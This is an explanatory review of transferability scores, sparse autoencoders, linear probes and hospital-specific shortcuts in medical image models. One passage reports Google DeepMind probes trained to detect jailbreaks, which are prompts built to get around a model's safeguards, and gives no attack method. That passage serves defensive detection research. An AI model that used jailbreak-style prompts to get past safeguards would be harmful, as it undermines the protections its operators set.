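In Banerjee and colleagues' study, the formula used to compare circuits mattered more than which images were sampled. Two samples of the same PACS style gave circuits that differed by 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while circuits from different styles differed by 0.50. But replacing the default comparison formula with one based on random paths through the circuit lowered the rank correlation from about 0.89 to 0.75, close to the 0.73 for source accuracy.

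The number of units kept in each layer had a smaller effect within a reasonable range. On PACS, the correlation was 0.71 with five units, 0.88 with 30 and 0.83 with 164. The best number was higher on datasets with more classes, at 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet. Comparing correlations requires target labels, but a user without them could add units until the circuit's own accuracy stopped rising quickly, which gave similar numbers of units.

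All three main studies used models that are small by current standards. Li's largest model had about 19 million parameters, and the standard vision transformer in the other two studies has 86 million. The only medical dataset in the three studies was Camelyon17, which included data from two new hospitals.

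## Identifying which features a domain needs

The methods described so far return a score or an estimated accuracy. Anyone who gets a poor forecast also needs to know the reason, because a missing feature needs a different fix from one that the model encodes but doesn't use. As a running example for this section, suppose a hospital wants a general image model to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. One useful sign might be the texture of the lesion's border, which can be smooth or break up into fine streaks.

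### A procedure in four steps

The procedure combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately:

1. List candidate features. Dermatologists can name the signs they look for, and a labelled sample from the hospital can suggest others if someone compares the images the model gets right with those it gets wrong.
2. Test whether the model encodes each feature, with a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder.
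3. Test whether the model uses the feature, by removing it from the representation and measuring how the output changes.
4. Examine what the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, since it may have missed features that the model encodes.

For the second step, dermatologists might mark 400 photographs as streaked or smooth. A probe trained on 300 of them could reach an AUROC of 0.93 on the rest. But if streaked lesions also tend to be larger and darker, the probe may have learned size or colour instead. The hospital can match the two groups on size and colour, or edit only the border, much as Muthyala and colleagues planted patterns in X-rays. A low AUROC is also ambiguous, because another layer may encode the texture, or 300 images may be too few for the probe to learn it.

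For the third step, let *v* be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing it from a representation *x* gives:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*

If removing the direction barely changes the model's melanoma probabilities, the output does not depend much on that direction. Removing a random direction gives a useful comparison. A related technique measures how the output responds when the representation moves slightly along such a direction, called a concept activation vector. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) applied these vectors to real skin-lesion models in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*.

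The results point to different remedies:

| Result for the border texture | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| No layer encodes it | Choose another model or fine-tune the whole network |
| Image patches encode it, but the summary does not | Classify from the patches |
| The summary encodes it, but the output does not depend on it | Retrain the last layer on local labels |
| The output depends on it | Check that the feature is still reliable on the hospital's own images |

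### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can only test for a feature that someone has already named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder can suggest features without labelled data. Researchers developed it because networks seem to encode more features than there are numbers in a representation, so a single number often responds to several unrelated properties.

The autoencoder turns a representation *x* into a longer list of unit activities *z*, then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

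*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*_dec is one unit's direction, so the reconstruction *x̂* is a weighted sum of the active units' directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, which leaves most units at zero for any given input. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *K* most active units.

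Suppose an autoencoder with three units encodes representations made of two numbers. The units' directions are (1, 0) for dark colour, (0, 1) for round shape and (0.6, 0.8) for a streaked border. The representation (3, 4) equals 5 times the border direction, and also 3 times the colour direction plus 4 times the shape direction. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the activity penalty is 5λ for the first and 7λ for the second, so training favours the border unit.

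If the autoencoder had only the colour and shape units, it would still reconstruct the representation perfectly. The active units would suggest a dark, round lesion but would not show its streaked border. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the right features.

Real autoencoders are much larger. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 49,152 units on a version of CLIP that represents each image patch with 768 numbers. To find out what a unit stands for, they looked at the images that activate it most. Because the autoencoder works on patches, they could also see which part of an image activates a unit, such as a dog's nose.

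### Forecasting what fine-tuning will change

A list of features does not show how performance will change. Zhang and colleagues, whose score forecasts this for language models, predict which units fine-tuning will shift by using its similarity to in-context learning, in which a model sees worked examples in its prompt but its weights stay the same. Their score takes three steps:

1. Run questions from the fine-tuning data through the model, with and without worked solutions in the prompt.
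2. Calculate each unit's average squared change in activity, and keep the 100 units that change most.
3. Run questions from another domain through the original model, and add up the activity of those 100 units.

If *D* is the set of 100 units and *h*ⱼ(*x*) is the activity of unit *j* on question *x*, the score is the average over the new domain's questions of:

Σ *h*ⱼ(*x*), summed over the units in *D*

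If those units have a total activity of 6 on engineering questions and 1 on law questions, fine-tuning should change performance more in engineering. A second version of the score replaces each unit's activity with the square of how much that activity changes when a few solved questions from the new domain are added to the prompt.

In-context examples identified many of the units that fine-tuning shifted most. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 predicted units were among the 100 that shifted most. Two random sets of 100 from the autoencoder's 28,672 units would share fewer than one on average. The overlap was 62 for programming problems and 57 for conversations about health. For the mathematics problems, it was much lower when the researchers used the model's raw numbers instead of autoencoder units.

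The table shows how well each version of the score correlated, across subjects, with the size of the performance change after fine-tuning on the mathematics problems.

| Model | Activity version | Worked-example version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The worked-example version also reached 0.77 for fine-tuning on programming and 0.71 for health. Every result was above 0.7 except the activity version on Gemma.

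These correlations probably overstate the score's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the subjects where performance had changed most and least, and leaving out the middle makes a correlation look stronger. They also tested few subjects. If they used four from each end, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.78 would be about 0.17 to 0.96, even before allowing for the selection.

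The score predicts how much performance will change but not whether it will rise or fall. This mattered little for Llama, whose performance fell in all 14 subjects, by 12 points in engineering and 0.1 in business. Qwen, however, lost 9.8 points in engineering and gained 1.5 in biology.

It can still help limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law examples to Qwen's training data, divided between the subjects in proportion to each subject's score. The resulting model performed more evenly across the two subjects. Its accuracy on a separate mathematics test was 80.1%, compared with 81.3% without the extra examples and 74.7% before fine-tuning.

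The method failed for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it correct ones to imitate. The predicted units overlapped much less with those that shifted, and the score correlated only weakly with the performance changes. The correlation was strong again when the researchers used the units that had actually shifted, but those are known only after training.

The score selects only from units that already exist, so it cannot show the hospital that border texture is missing. It also requires a model that can learn from examples in its prompt, and an ordinary image classifier cannot.

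### Feature overlap and task complexity

Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, proposes two measures that need no target labels. The Feature Overlap Rate (FOR) is the share of a target representation that lies in the directions the source data use:

FOR = average over target inputs of ‖projection of *f* onto the source directions‖² / ‖*f*‖²

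In practice, the source directions are the principal components that together account for 95% of the source data's variance. For example, if the representations of source images vary only in the first two of their three numbers, projecting onto the source directions sets the third number to zero. A target representation of (2, 2, 1) has a squared length of 9, and its projection, (2, 2, 0), has a squared length of 8, so the overlap is 8/9, or about 0.89.

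Effective Task Complexity (ETC) measures how evenly the target data divide into subtasks:

ETC = Σ πᵢ log(1/πᵢ)

where πᵢ is the share of the data in subtask *i*. Gao estimates the subtasks by sorting the target representations into as many clusters as the task has labels. With logarithms to base 2, two equal clusters give 1 bit, and a 90–10 split gives 0.47.

Gao combines the measures in an upper bound on target error:

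target error ≤ source error + α(1 − FOR) + β·ETC + √[ (KL(*q*‖*p*) + log(2√*n*/δ)) / (2*n*) ]

The constants α and β set the weight of each measure. The last term accounts for having only *n* source examples. It grows with KL(*q*‖*p*), the distance between the distribution over classifiers after training (*q*) and the one before training (*p*). δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

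The proof does not establish this bound. It derives a term with √(1 − FOR), then replaces it with 1 − FOR. That step requires 1 − FOR to be at least as large, but it is smaller when FOR is between 0 and 1. At an overlap of 0.75, for example, √(1 − FOR) is 0.5 and 1 − FOR is 0.25. Gao also adds the complexity term heuristically.

The experiments used six pairs of English-language tasks, such as detecting paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Gao fine-tuned the language model BERT on the first task in each pair and tested it on the second without further training. According to the paper, overlap and complexity together explained 83% of the variance in error on the second task, while three standard distances each explained 7% to 11%.

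The published values for the six pairs contradict that comparison. A straight-line fit to them gives an R² of 0.92 for the Wasserstein distance (a form of the earth mover's distance), while the paper reports 0.09. The same kind of fit gives 0.94 for overlap and 0.96 for complexity. Some of the complexity values are also impossible under the stated method. Two clusters cannot give more than 1 bit, but three of the four pairs with two target labels have values from 1.04 to 1.18.

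Even a correct calculation of overlap would not reveal a feature that the model doesn't encode. If the model represents streaked and smooth lesions identically, the difference between them adds nothing outside the source directions, and the overlap can still be 1, the maximum.

### Features that a model encodes but does not use

Lim and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a model can encode useful features without using them for a task. They compared CLIP before and after a form of adaptation that adds trainable inputs but leaves the original weights unchanged. For each class, they counted the autoencoder units that were highly active both before and after adaptation, and those that became highly active only afterward. The table shows the average counts per class for three of their 11 datasets.

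| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Units active both times | Newly active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.8 | 0.01 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.9 | 4.1 |

Adaptation raised CLIP's accuracy on flowers by almost 32 points with almost no change in the most active units. CLIP had already encoded useful properties of the flowers, and adaptation mostly changed how it connected those properties to the class names. A probe for the properties would probably have succeeded before adaptation, even though the model often gave the wrong name. On satellite images, which differ more from CLIP's usual data, adaptation also made other units active.

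The study may underestimate how often adaptation creates new features. The researchers used the same autoencoder before and after adaptation, and they had trained it on the unadapted model with ImageNet photographs, so it could not show a new feature for which it had no unit. They also did not test full fine-tuning, which may create more new features than adaptation that leaves the weights frozen.

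Intervening on features gives more direct evidence that the model uses them. When Lim and colleagues switched off the autoencoder units most active for each ImageNet class, accuracy dropped sharply, while switching off random units had little effect until they removed many. Replacing CLIP's representation with the autoencoder's full reconstruction lowered accuracy by itself, from 68.3% to 64.8%, so the effect of removing a unit has to be measured against 64.8%.

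*Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on one image. A model classified a waterbird photographed on land as a landbird with 54% confidence. Setting the units for "tree" and "rock" to zero changed the answer to waterbird, with 89% confidence. Increasing both units raised the model's confidence in landbird to 94%. The model had encoded the bird, but the background affected its answer too much.

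For the melanoma model, the equivalent test would be to switch off the border unit and check whether the melanoma probability falls. The hospital should run this test on its own images, because Li, Kaufmann and colleagues showed in their bracket experiments that a component with little effect on familiar data can matter greatly on new data.

### Features without a unit of their own

An autoencoder trained on general images may have no unit for the border of a skin lesion, even if the model encodes that border. Training minimises the average error, and a unit for a feature that appears in one image in 10,000 reduces that average very little. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes rare, specialised concepts as practically invisible to general autoencoders.

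*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) measured this problem with artificial data whose true features were known. Each representation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. All four still reproduced about 71% of the variance, which many researchers would have taken as a sign of success.

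The usual quality checks on real models may not expose the problem either. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models while keeping key parts at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a measure of how easily their units can be explained in words, and normal autoencoders scored 0.90. So a unit with a convincing label, such as "streaked border", is weak evidence that the model itself uses that feature.

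One response is to train the autoencoder on data from the specialist field. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, did this with 195,000 medical questions and answers. Their autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more of the variance on medical text than general ones of similar size. The medical autoencoders had units for infectious mononucleosis and thigh bone fractures, while example units from the general autoencoder included one for the word "often" and one for the articles "a" and "an".

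Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the specialised autoencoders were trained on this kind of text. The approach also needs a lot of data. The medical set contained about 50 million tokens, and a hospital with a few thousand skin photographs has nothing comparable. An autoencoder trained on a public medical collection might be more practical. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that autoencoders can extract features matching anatomy from medical image models trained without labels. But anatomy appears in every scan, so extracting it is an easier test than extracting a rare kind of border.

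The fourth step is to check what such an autoencoder still misses. O'Neill and colleagues calculate the error for each input, *e* = *x* − *x̂*, and fit a linear map that predicts *e* from *x*. If the map predicts the error well, the autoencoder has probably missed features that the model encodes as directions. The errors were less predictable for the medical autoencoders than for the general ones, which suggests the medical ones missed fewer such features.

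This test shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it. The hospital could check whether it is the border texture by training the same probe separately on the original representation, the reconstruction and the error. If the probe works on the original and the error but fails on the reconstruction, the model encodes the texture and the autoencoder has lost it.

Sometimes a model's answers show that the autoencoder lacks a feature. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all of London's boroughs, but an autoencoder with 34 million units had features for only about 60% of them.

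### Comparison with simple probes

If autoencoders find the features that matter, a classifier that uses a few of their units should perform better on new data than a probe on the whole representation, which has more ways to learn shortcuts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary probing methods, then checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the final result.

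It did not help on average, even with few training examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, the autoencoder probes did no better than ordinary ones when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse on eight tasks where the test data had shifted. One of these tasks was to recognise whether a sentence mentioned a living room. A single unit reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase. A border unit could fail in the same way if it was active on close-up medical photographs but not on phone pictures.

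*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several early results that favoured autoencoders until the researchers built stronger baselines. For example, autoencoder probes that combined information from all the words in a text beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes did the same.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result for detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used about 20 autoencoder units matched it on familiar data but did worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

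When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original representation, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new data. The autoencoder had lost information that mattered much more on the new data. The team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considers them useful for investigating unexplained behaviour.

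Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these tests do not assess autoencoders on what they are for. He argued that even with a perfect list of a model's features, a classifier that uses a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thinks a fairer test would have people read the units' descriptions and decide which units a classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

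Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to that fairer test, using a language model to choose the relevant units. This raised AUROC under distribution shift by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of three tasks, much less than the drop the shift had caused.

Zhang's score is a partial counterexample. For Qwen, it correlated at 0.79 with the size of the performance changes, while predictions from raw activity and from all the autoencoder's units reached only 0.03 and 0.08. But neither baseline included a step to identify what fine-tuning would shift, so much of the gain may come from that step rather than from the autoencoder.

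If the hospital's dermatologists suspect that border texture matters and can label examples, a linear probe requires fewer resources and is probably more reliable. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to label.

### Features that nobody thought to list

Dermatologists can list the signs they use, but they may not think of the lighting or the camera. Smith and colleagues accidentally found a feature that was similarly easy to overlook. One of the units that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could score well by detecting question marks. The team doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

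Researchers can make similar discoveries with simple probes by examining what the probes respond to. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder unit to find that text written by ChatGPT in one dataset ended with a full stop more often than human text did. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation. The advantage of an autoencoder is that it provides many separate features to inspect instead of a probe's single direction.

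A labelled sample of the model's mistakes can narrow the search for the features a domain needs. Li, Chen and colleagues compared the units that were active when a model classified images correctly with those active when it made mistakes, such as labelling canoes as paddles. They applied this comparison to about 1,900 failures in 38 classes, and it pointed to seven kinds of cause, including reliance on the background and a missing key concept.

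None of these methods can directly find a feature that the model does not encode, because no unit or direction corresponds to it. The hospital would have to look for signs that a feature is missing. It could search for pairs of lesions that have nearly identical representations but different diagnoses, and ask dermatologists what distinguishes them. If they often name the border, the hospital has a candidate feature to label and probe. This search requires confirmed diagnoses from the new domain, and it can only find differences that the dermatologists can see.

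## Clinical imaging

The overall shape of a dog is often enough to identify it in a photograph, but chest X-rays all show the same large structures, and the sign of disease may be a slight change in texture in one small area. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues, 2024) gives this difference as a reason why ImageNet photographs may not be the best pre-training data for medical images.

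*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gave early evidence that features learned from photographs help less in medical imaging than people had assumed. On two large tasks, pre-training on ImageNet brought little benefit, and small, simple networks did about as well as standard ImageNet designs.

Later results were more mixed. According to *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), the benefit of transfer learning depends on the size of the medical dataset, its similarity to ImageNet and the type of network. On chest X-rays and tissue images, a vision transformer gained a lot from reused features, while older designs gained much less. Every network gained on skin-lesion photographs, which were the medical images most like ImageNet's. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification* (2021) reports that the most important features come from the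 lower and middle layers, which usually respond to edges and textures rather than whole objects.

Pre-training does not always help. In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, a network with random starting weights came second of 23 at estimating age from brain scans. It beat all seven networks of the same design that were pre-trained on the full set of about 114,000 head-and-neck scans. However, it ranked near the bottom at outlining kidney tumours and brain arteries.

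### Transferability scores on medical images

Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues (2023), in *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks*, tested seven transferability scores on three tasks: separating melanoma from benign skin lesions, separating malignant from benign breast tissue, and classifying brain tumours on MRI. They fine-tuned ten networks pre-trained on ImageNet, each with 75 combinations of settings per task. Careless fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the results, given these 2,250 training runs.

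No score worked on all three tasks. LogME was among the best for brain tumours and breast tissue, with a Kendall's tau of 0.58 on brain tumours, but its correlation on skin lesions was negative. A random ordering of ten candidates gives a tau outside the range between -0.5 and 0.5 about one time in twenty. Of the seven brain-tumour results, only LogME's was outside that range.

Chaves and colleagues tested whether the scores failed because medical images differ from photographs or because medical datasets have few classes. If the difference in images were the cause, the scores should have recovered once the networks had trained on medical images, but only the scores that use a model's output classes, such as LEEP, did well. The small number of classes did not explain the failure either. When the team merged 37 breeds of cat and dog into two classes, the correlations fell but stayed high.

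LEEP and the older negative conditional entropy also ranked models well on images from a second source, such as skin photographs from smartphones. But the researchers used labelled images from the second source to score networks they had already fine-tuned, and anyone who has both can measure the error rate directly.

### Choosing the source dataset

A hospital can also choose which data its network learned from. Juodelyte and colleagues fine-tuned more than 20,000 networks to measure how much the source data and the architecture each matter. The 11 target datasets came from MedMNIST, a public collection of standardised medical datasets, and had about 100 training images per class. The 15 source datasets included ImageNet, the large radiology collection RadImageNet, and the MedMNIST datasets themselves.

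More source data did not reliably improve transfer. On seven of nine targets, a network trained on 546 breast ultrasound images transferred better than one trained on 13,932 abdominal CT slices. Matching the body part was not enough either. For detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, a network pre-trained on other chest X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.93, while networks pre-trained on ImageNet and on a mixture of the other MedMNIST datasets both reached 0.98. ImageNet was a good default, but a medical source did better on four of the 11 targets. The largest gain was on retinal scans, where RadImageNet raised AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97.

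Juodelyte and colleagues argue that scores based only on existing features have a built-in bias. A network trained on the target data itself will usually have the best features for that data, so such a score will tend to choose it, even when a network with broader training would end up better. Their own score therefore also estimates how easily a network can learn new local patterns. It has three steps:

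1. Compute the target images' representations and learn a projection that moves images of the same class closer together, as fine-tuning would.
2. Find each image's five nearest neighbours after the projection, and use their labels to estimate the probability of its true label.
3. Calculate how strongly one round of training would change the weights in the network's second convolutional layer, and divide this by the same quantity for the first layer.

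The first layer mostly detects edges and changes little during fine-tuning, so it serves as a reference. The formula rescales the ratio from step 3 to between 0 and 1 across the candidates, then multiplies it by the result of step 2. The table gives the weighted tau for choosing a source, with averages calculated from the published results for the 11 targets.

| Score | Lowest | Highest | Average |
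|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based score | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| N-LEEP | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| LEEP | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| LogME | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| PARC | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| NCTI | −0.37 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The new score was best on eight targets, but it did not differ significantly from the next four in the table. SFDA is missing because it gave every source the same perfect score on both two-class targets.

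The new score did not work for choosing an architecture. When all nine candidates were pretrained on ImageNet and differed only in architecture, five of the seven scores, including the new one, mostly ranked them backwards. The researchers then reversed those five scores, which made most of the correlations positive. A hospital could not have known to reverse them without first measuring the correct ranking. Even after the reversal, the differences between the scores could have been due to chance.

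### A high correlation that depended on a few models

LogME did much better in *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (Singh, Li and Al Khalil, 2025), which tested models that recognise which stage of an operation a video frame shows. The study compared 15 pre-trained models on operations to remove the oesophagus and 12 of them on hysterectomies. LogME's weighted tau was about 0.83 on both.

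Most of that correlation came from the best and worst models. On the oesophagus videos, removing the three best models lowered tau to 0.24, and removing the three worst as well lowered it to −0.07. On the hysterectomy videos, removing only the best model lowered it from 0.83 to 0.36. LogME could separate strong models from weak ones, but it helped little when the candidates' accuracies were within 5 to 7 points of each other. TransRate did worse, with negative correlations on both datasets.

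### When the correct ranking is itself unstable

Each of Juodelyte's correlations comes from one sample of the target data. For eight of the same targets, Claßen and colleagues drew five random samples at each of several sizes, keeping the class proportions the same. The smallest breast ultrasound samples had about 27 images each, 5% of the 546 available. LogME ranked a network trained on blood cells first of 12 candidates on four of those five samples and last on the fifth. LEEP ranked it last on all five. The rankings became steadier as the samples grew, but the hospitals that most need a forecast are those with little labelled data.

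The reference ranking also changed with the performance measure. On breast ultrasound, a network trained on colon tissue tied for second place by accuracy but came eleventh by AUROC, which depends only on how well a model orders the cases. The test set has just 156 images. The published accuracies imply that the first-place network classified only four more of them correctly than each of the four networks tied for second, so a score that ranks the networks differently is not necessarily wrong.

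Fine-tuning on different samples also changed the networks' ranking. The blood-cell network came third, sixth or tenth by AUROC on breast ultrasound, depending on the training images.

When the target was blood-cell images, every candidate network reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so ranking them by AUROC has almost no practical meaning. But their accuracy on 3,421 test images ranged from 90.4% to 97.4%, a gap too wide to be noise. The choice of network would therefore matter to a hospital that needs a single answer for each cell.

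These problems do not fully explain the scores' poor results. Agreement with the reference ranking stayed low for both measures, even when Claßen and colleagues calculated the scores on the full training sets. Always choosing ImageNet would have done reasonably well by comparison. According to their published accuracies, this fixed rule would have picked the best candidate on four of the eight targets and lost 2 to 9 points on the others. Like other fixed rules, though, it was chosen with the results already known.

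The scores also did not indicate when pre-training was unnecessary. On three sets of abdominal CT slices, networks trained only on the target data slightly outperformed all the fine-tuned ones, although the training set-ups were not identical.

### Outlining organs and tumours

Segmentation poses a different problem, because the model labels every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions). No single representation summarises the scan, and healthy background can outnumber tumour by thousands to one. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Pick the Best Pre-trained Model*, designed a score called CC-FV for this case. It combines two measurements:

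- Class consistency compares the features of, say, liver tumours in one patient with those in another, using the Wasserstein distance. A small distance is good, because the model then represents tumours alike in different patients.
- Feature variety measures how evenly features from the whole scan spread out. It is meant to catch models that look consistent only because they represent everything alike.

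The score is the logarithm of variety divided by the consistency distance, averaged over several layers. Yang and colleagues tested it on five sets of CT scans, each time with candidate models pre-trained on the other four. The table shows weighted tau.

| Score | Liver | Lung | Pancreas | Spleen | Colon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-FV | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
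| GBC | 0.12 | −0.16 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| LEEP | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| TransRate | −0.18 | −0.10 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| LogME | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.33 | 0.28 | −0.23 | 0.02 |

CC-FV had the best average, although it came first only on the liver. GBC matched or beat it on three tasks but failed on the other two. No method worked on lung nodules. Most of CC-FV's success came from class consistency. Without the variety term, class consistency averaged 0.47, and it scored 0.32 on the lung, higher than the full CC-FV.

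The much larger 3D benchmark also found more success with segmentation. Its own score shortlisted three of 23 models for each task, and the shortlist included the best model on four of nine segmentation tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. The shortlists missed the best model on all five classification and regression tasks, but this is weak evidence against the score, because random shortlists would do the same about half the time.

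Using the same model for every segmentation task is a poor alternative to forecasting which will perform best. Seven different models came first across the nine tasks, and the best model for outlining multiple sclerosis lesions came 21st for the arteries of the brain. *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation of Medical Foundation Models for Segmentation* (2026) argues that segmentation depends more on preserving local structure near class boundaries than on separating classes overall, and that scores designed for classification do not measure this structure.

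How much the choice of starting point matters depends on how the hospital will train the model. Hidy, Bakos and Lukács (2024), in *Enhancing pretraining efficiency for medical image segmentation via transferability metrics*, started from copies of three networks saved at different stages of ImageNet training. When they fine-tuned a standard U-Net on heart scans, the worst starting point reached 99% of the best one's Dice score. When they froze the pre-trained part of a transformer-based network, the worst reached only 80% of the best. Copies from earlier in training often worked better on the medical task, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy.

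### Features that identify the hospital

Another approach is to check whether the representation reveals which hospital an image came from. Hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently, so a pathology model can learn to recognise the hospital as well as the disease, and use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this in ten models. They used 2,000 small images of five types of cancer from five centres. For each image, they found the *k* = 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated a robustness index:

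R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

The index is the number of neighbours that share an image's cancer type divided by the number that share its centre, with both counted across all the images. If an average image has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 0.75. A score below 1 means the centre shapes the representation more than the cancer type does. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a linear classifier could identify the centre from its representations 99.3% of the time, compared with 83% for the cancer type.

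The signature also affected the errors. De Jong and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours behind each wrong answer. For the two cancers with images from all five centres, a fifth of these neighbours would be expected to come from the image's own centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from that centre. These errors occurred at centres whose images the classifier already had, so they do not show what would happen at a new centre.

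A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre adds to both counts in this index, although it cannot show which of the two brought the images together. PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen and colleagues published in 2026, therefore counts only two kinds of neighbour:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and OS is the number with different biology from the same centre. If SO is 5 and OS is 15, the index is 0.25. The benchmark covers 28 biological classes and 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

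Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that many images have no neighbours of either kind and drop out of the index. On PathoROB's breast cancer images, only 10% to 46% of the images counted, depending on the model. Their alternative searches outward from every image until it finds five neighbours of each kind, and compares the average distances:

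margin = (*d*_OS − *d*_SO) / (*d*_OS + *d*_SO)

If the matching tissue from another centre lies at an average distance of 0.2 and the other tissue from the same centre at 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative margin means that the centre affects the distances more than the tissue type does. The table shows results for four pathology models and for DINOv2-B, which was trained only on everyday images. The accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers and give each class equal weight.

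| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, which of two centres | RI | Median margin | Images with margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 23% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 35% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, but their margins are at opposite ends of the range. A much simpler measurement, the accuracy of the centre classifier, gives nearly the same ranking in reverse. Its rank correlation with the median margin was −0.94 across the 20 pathology models. The margin's main advantage is that it gives a value for each image, and even the best models had some images for which the centre dominated.

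### Whether the signature predicts losses at new centres

To test whether these measurements predict failures, Grisi and colleagues repeated an experiment from PathoROB. They trained linear probes on each model's representations and gradually strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis in the training data. In the breast cancer test, each centre at first supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal images. By the end, one centre supplied all the tumour images and the other supplied all the normal ones.

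The researchers measured lost accuracy as a share of the original accuracy above chance. A two-class probe that falls from 95% to 79% has lost about 35% of its advantage over guessing, while one that falls from 60% to 50% has lost all of it. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's median margin and how well its performance held up.

| Images | Centres in the training data | New centres |
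|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Four cancer types | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Tissue from the oesophagus | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The margin therefore predicted losses at new centres, but less accurately than at familiar ones, where the older index did about as well. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.25 to 0.85. The margin also predicts only how much performance a model loses when its training data contain a shortcut that the researchers built in, which is narrower than accuracy at a new hospital.

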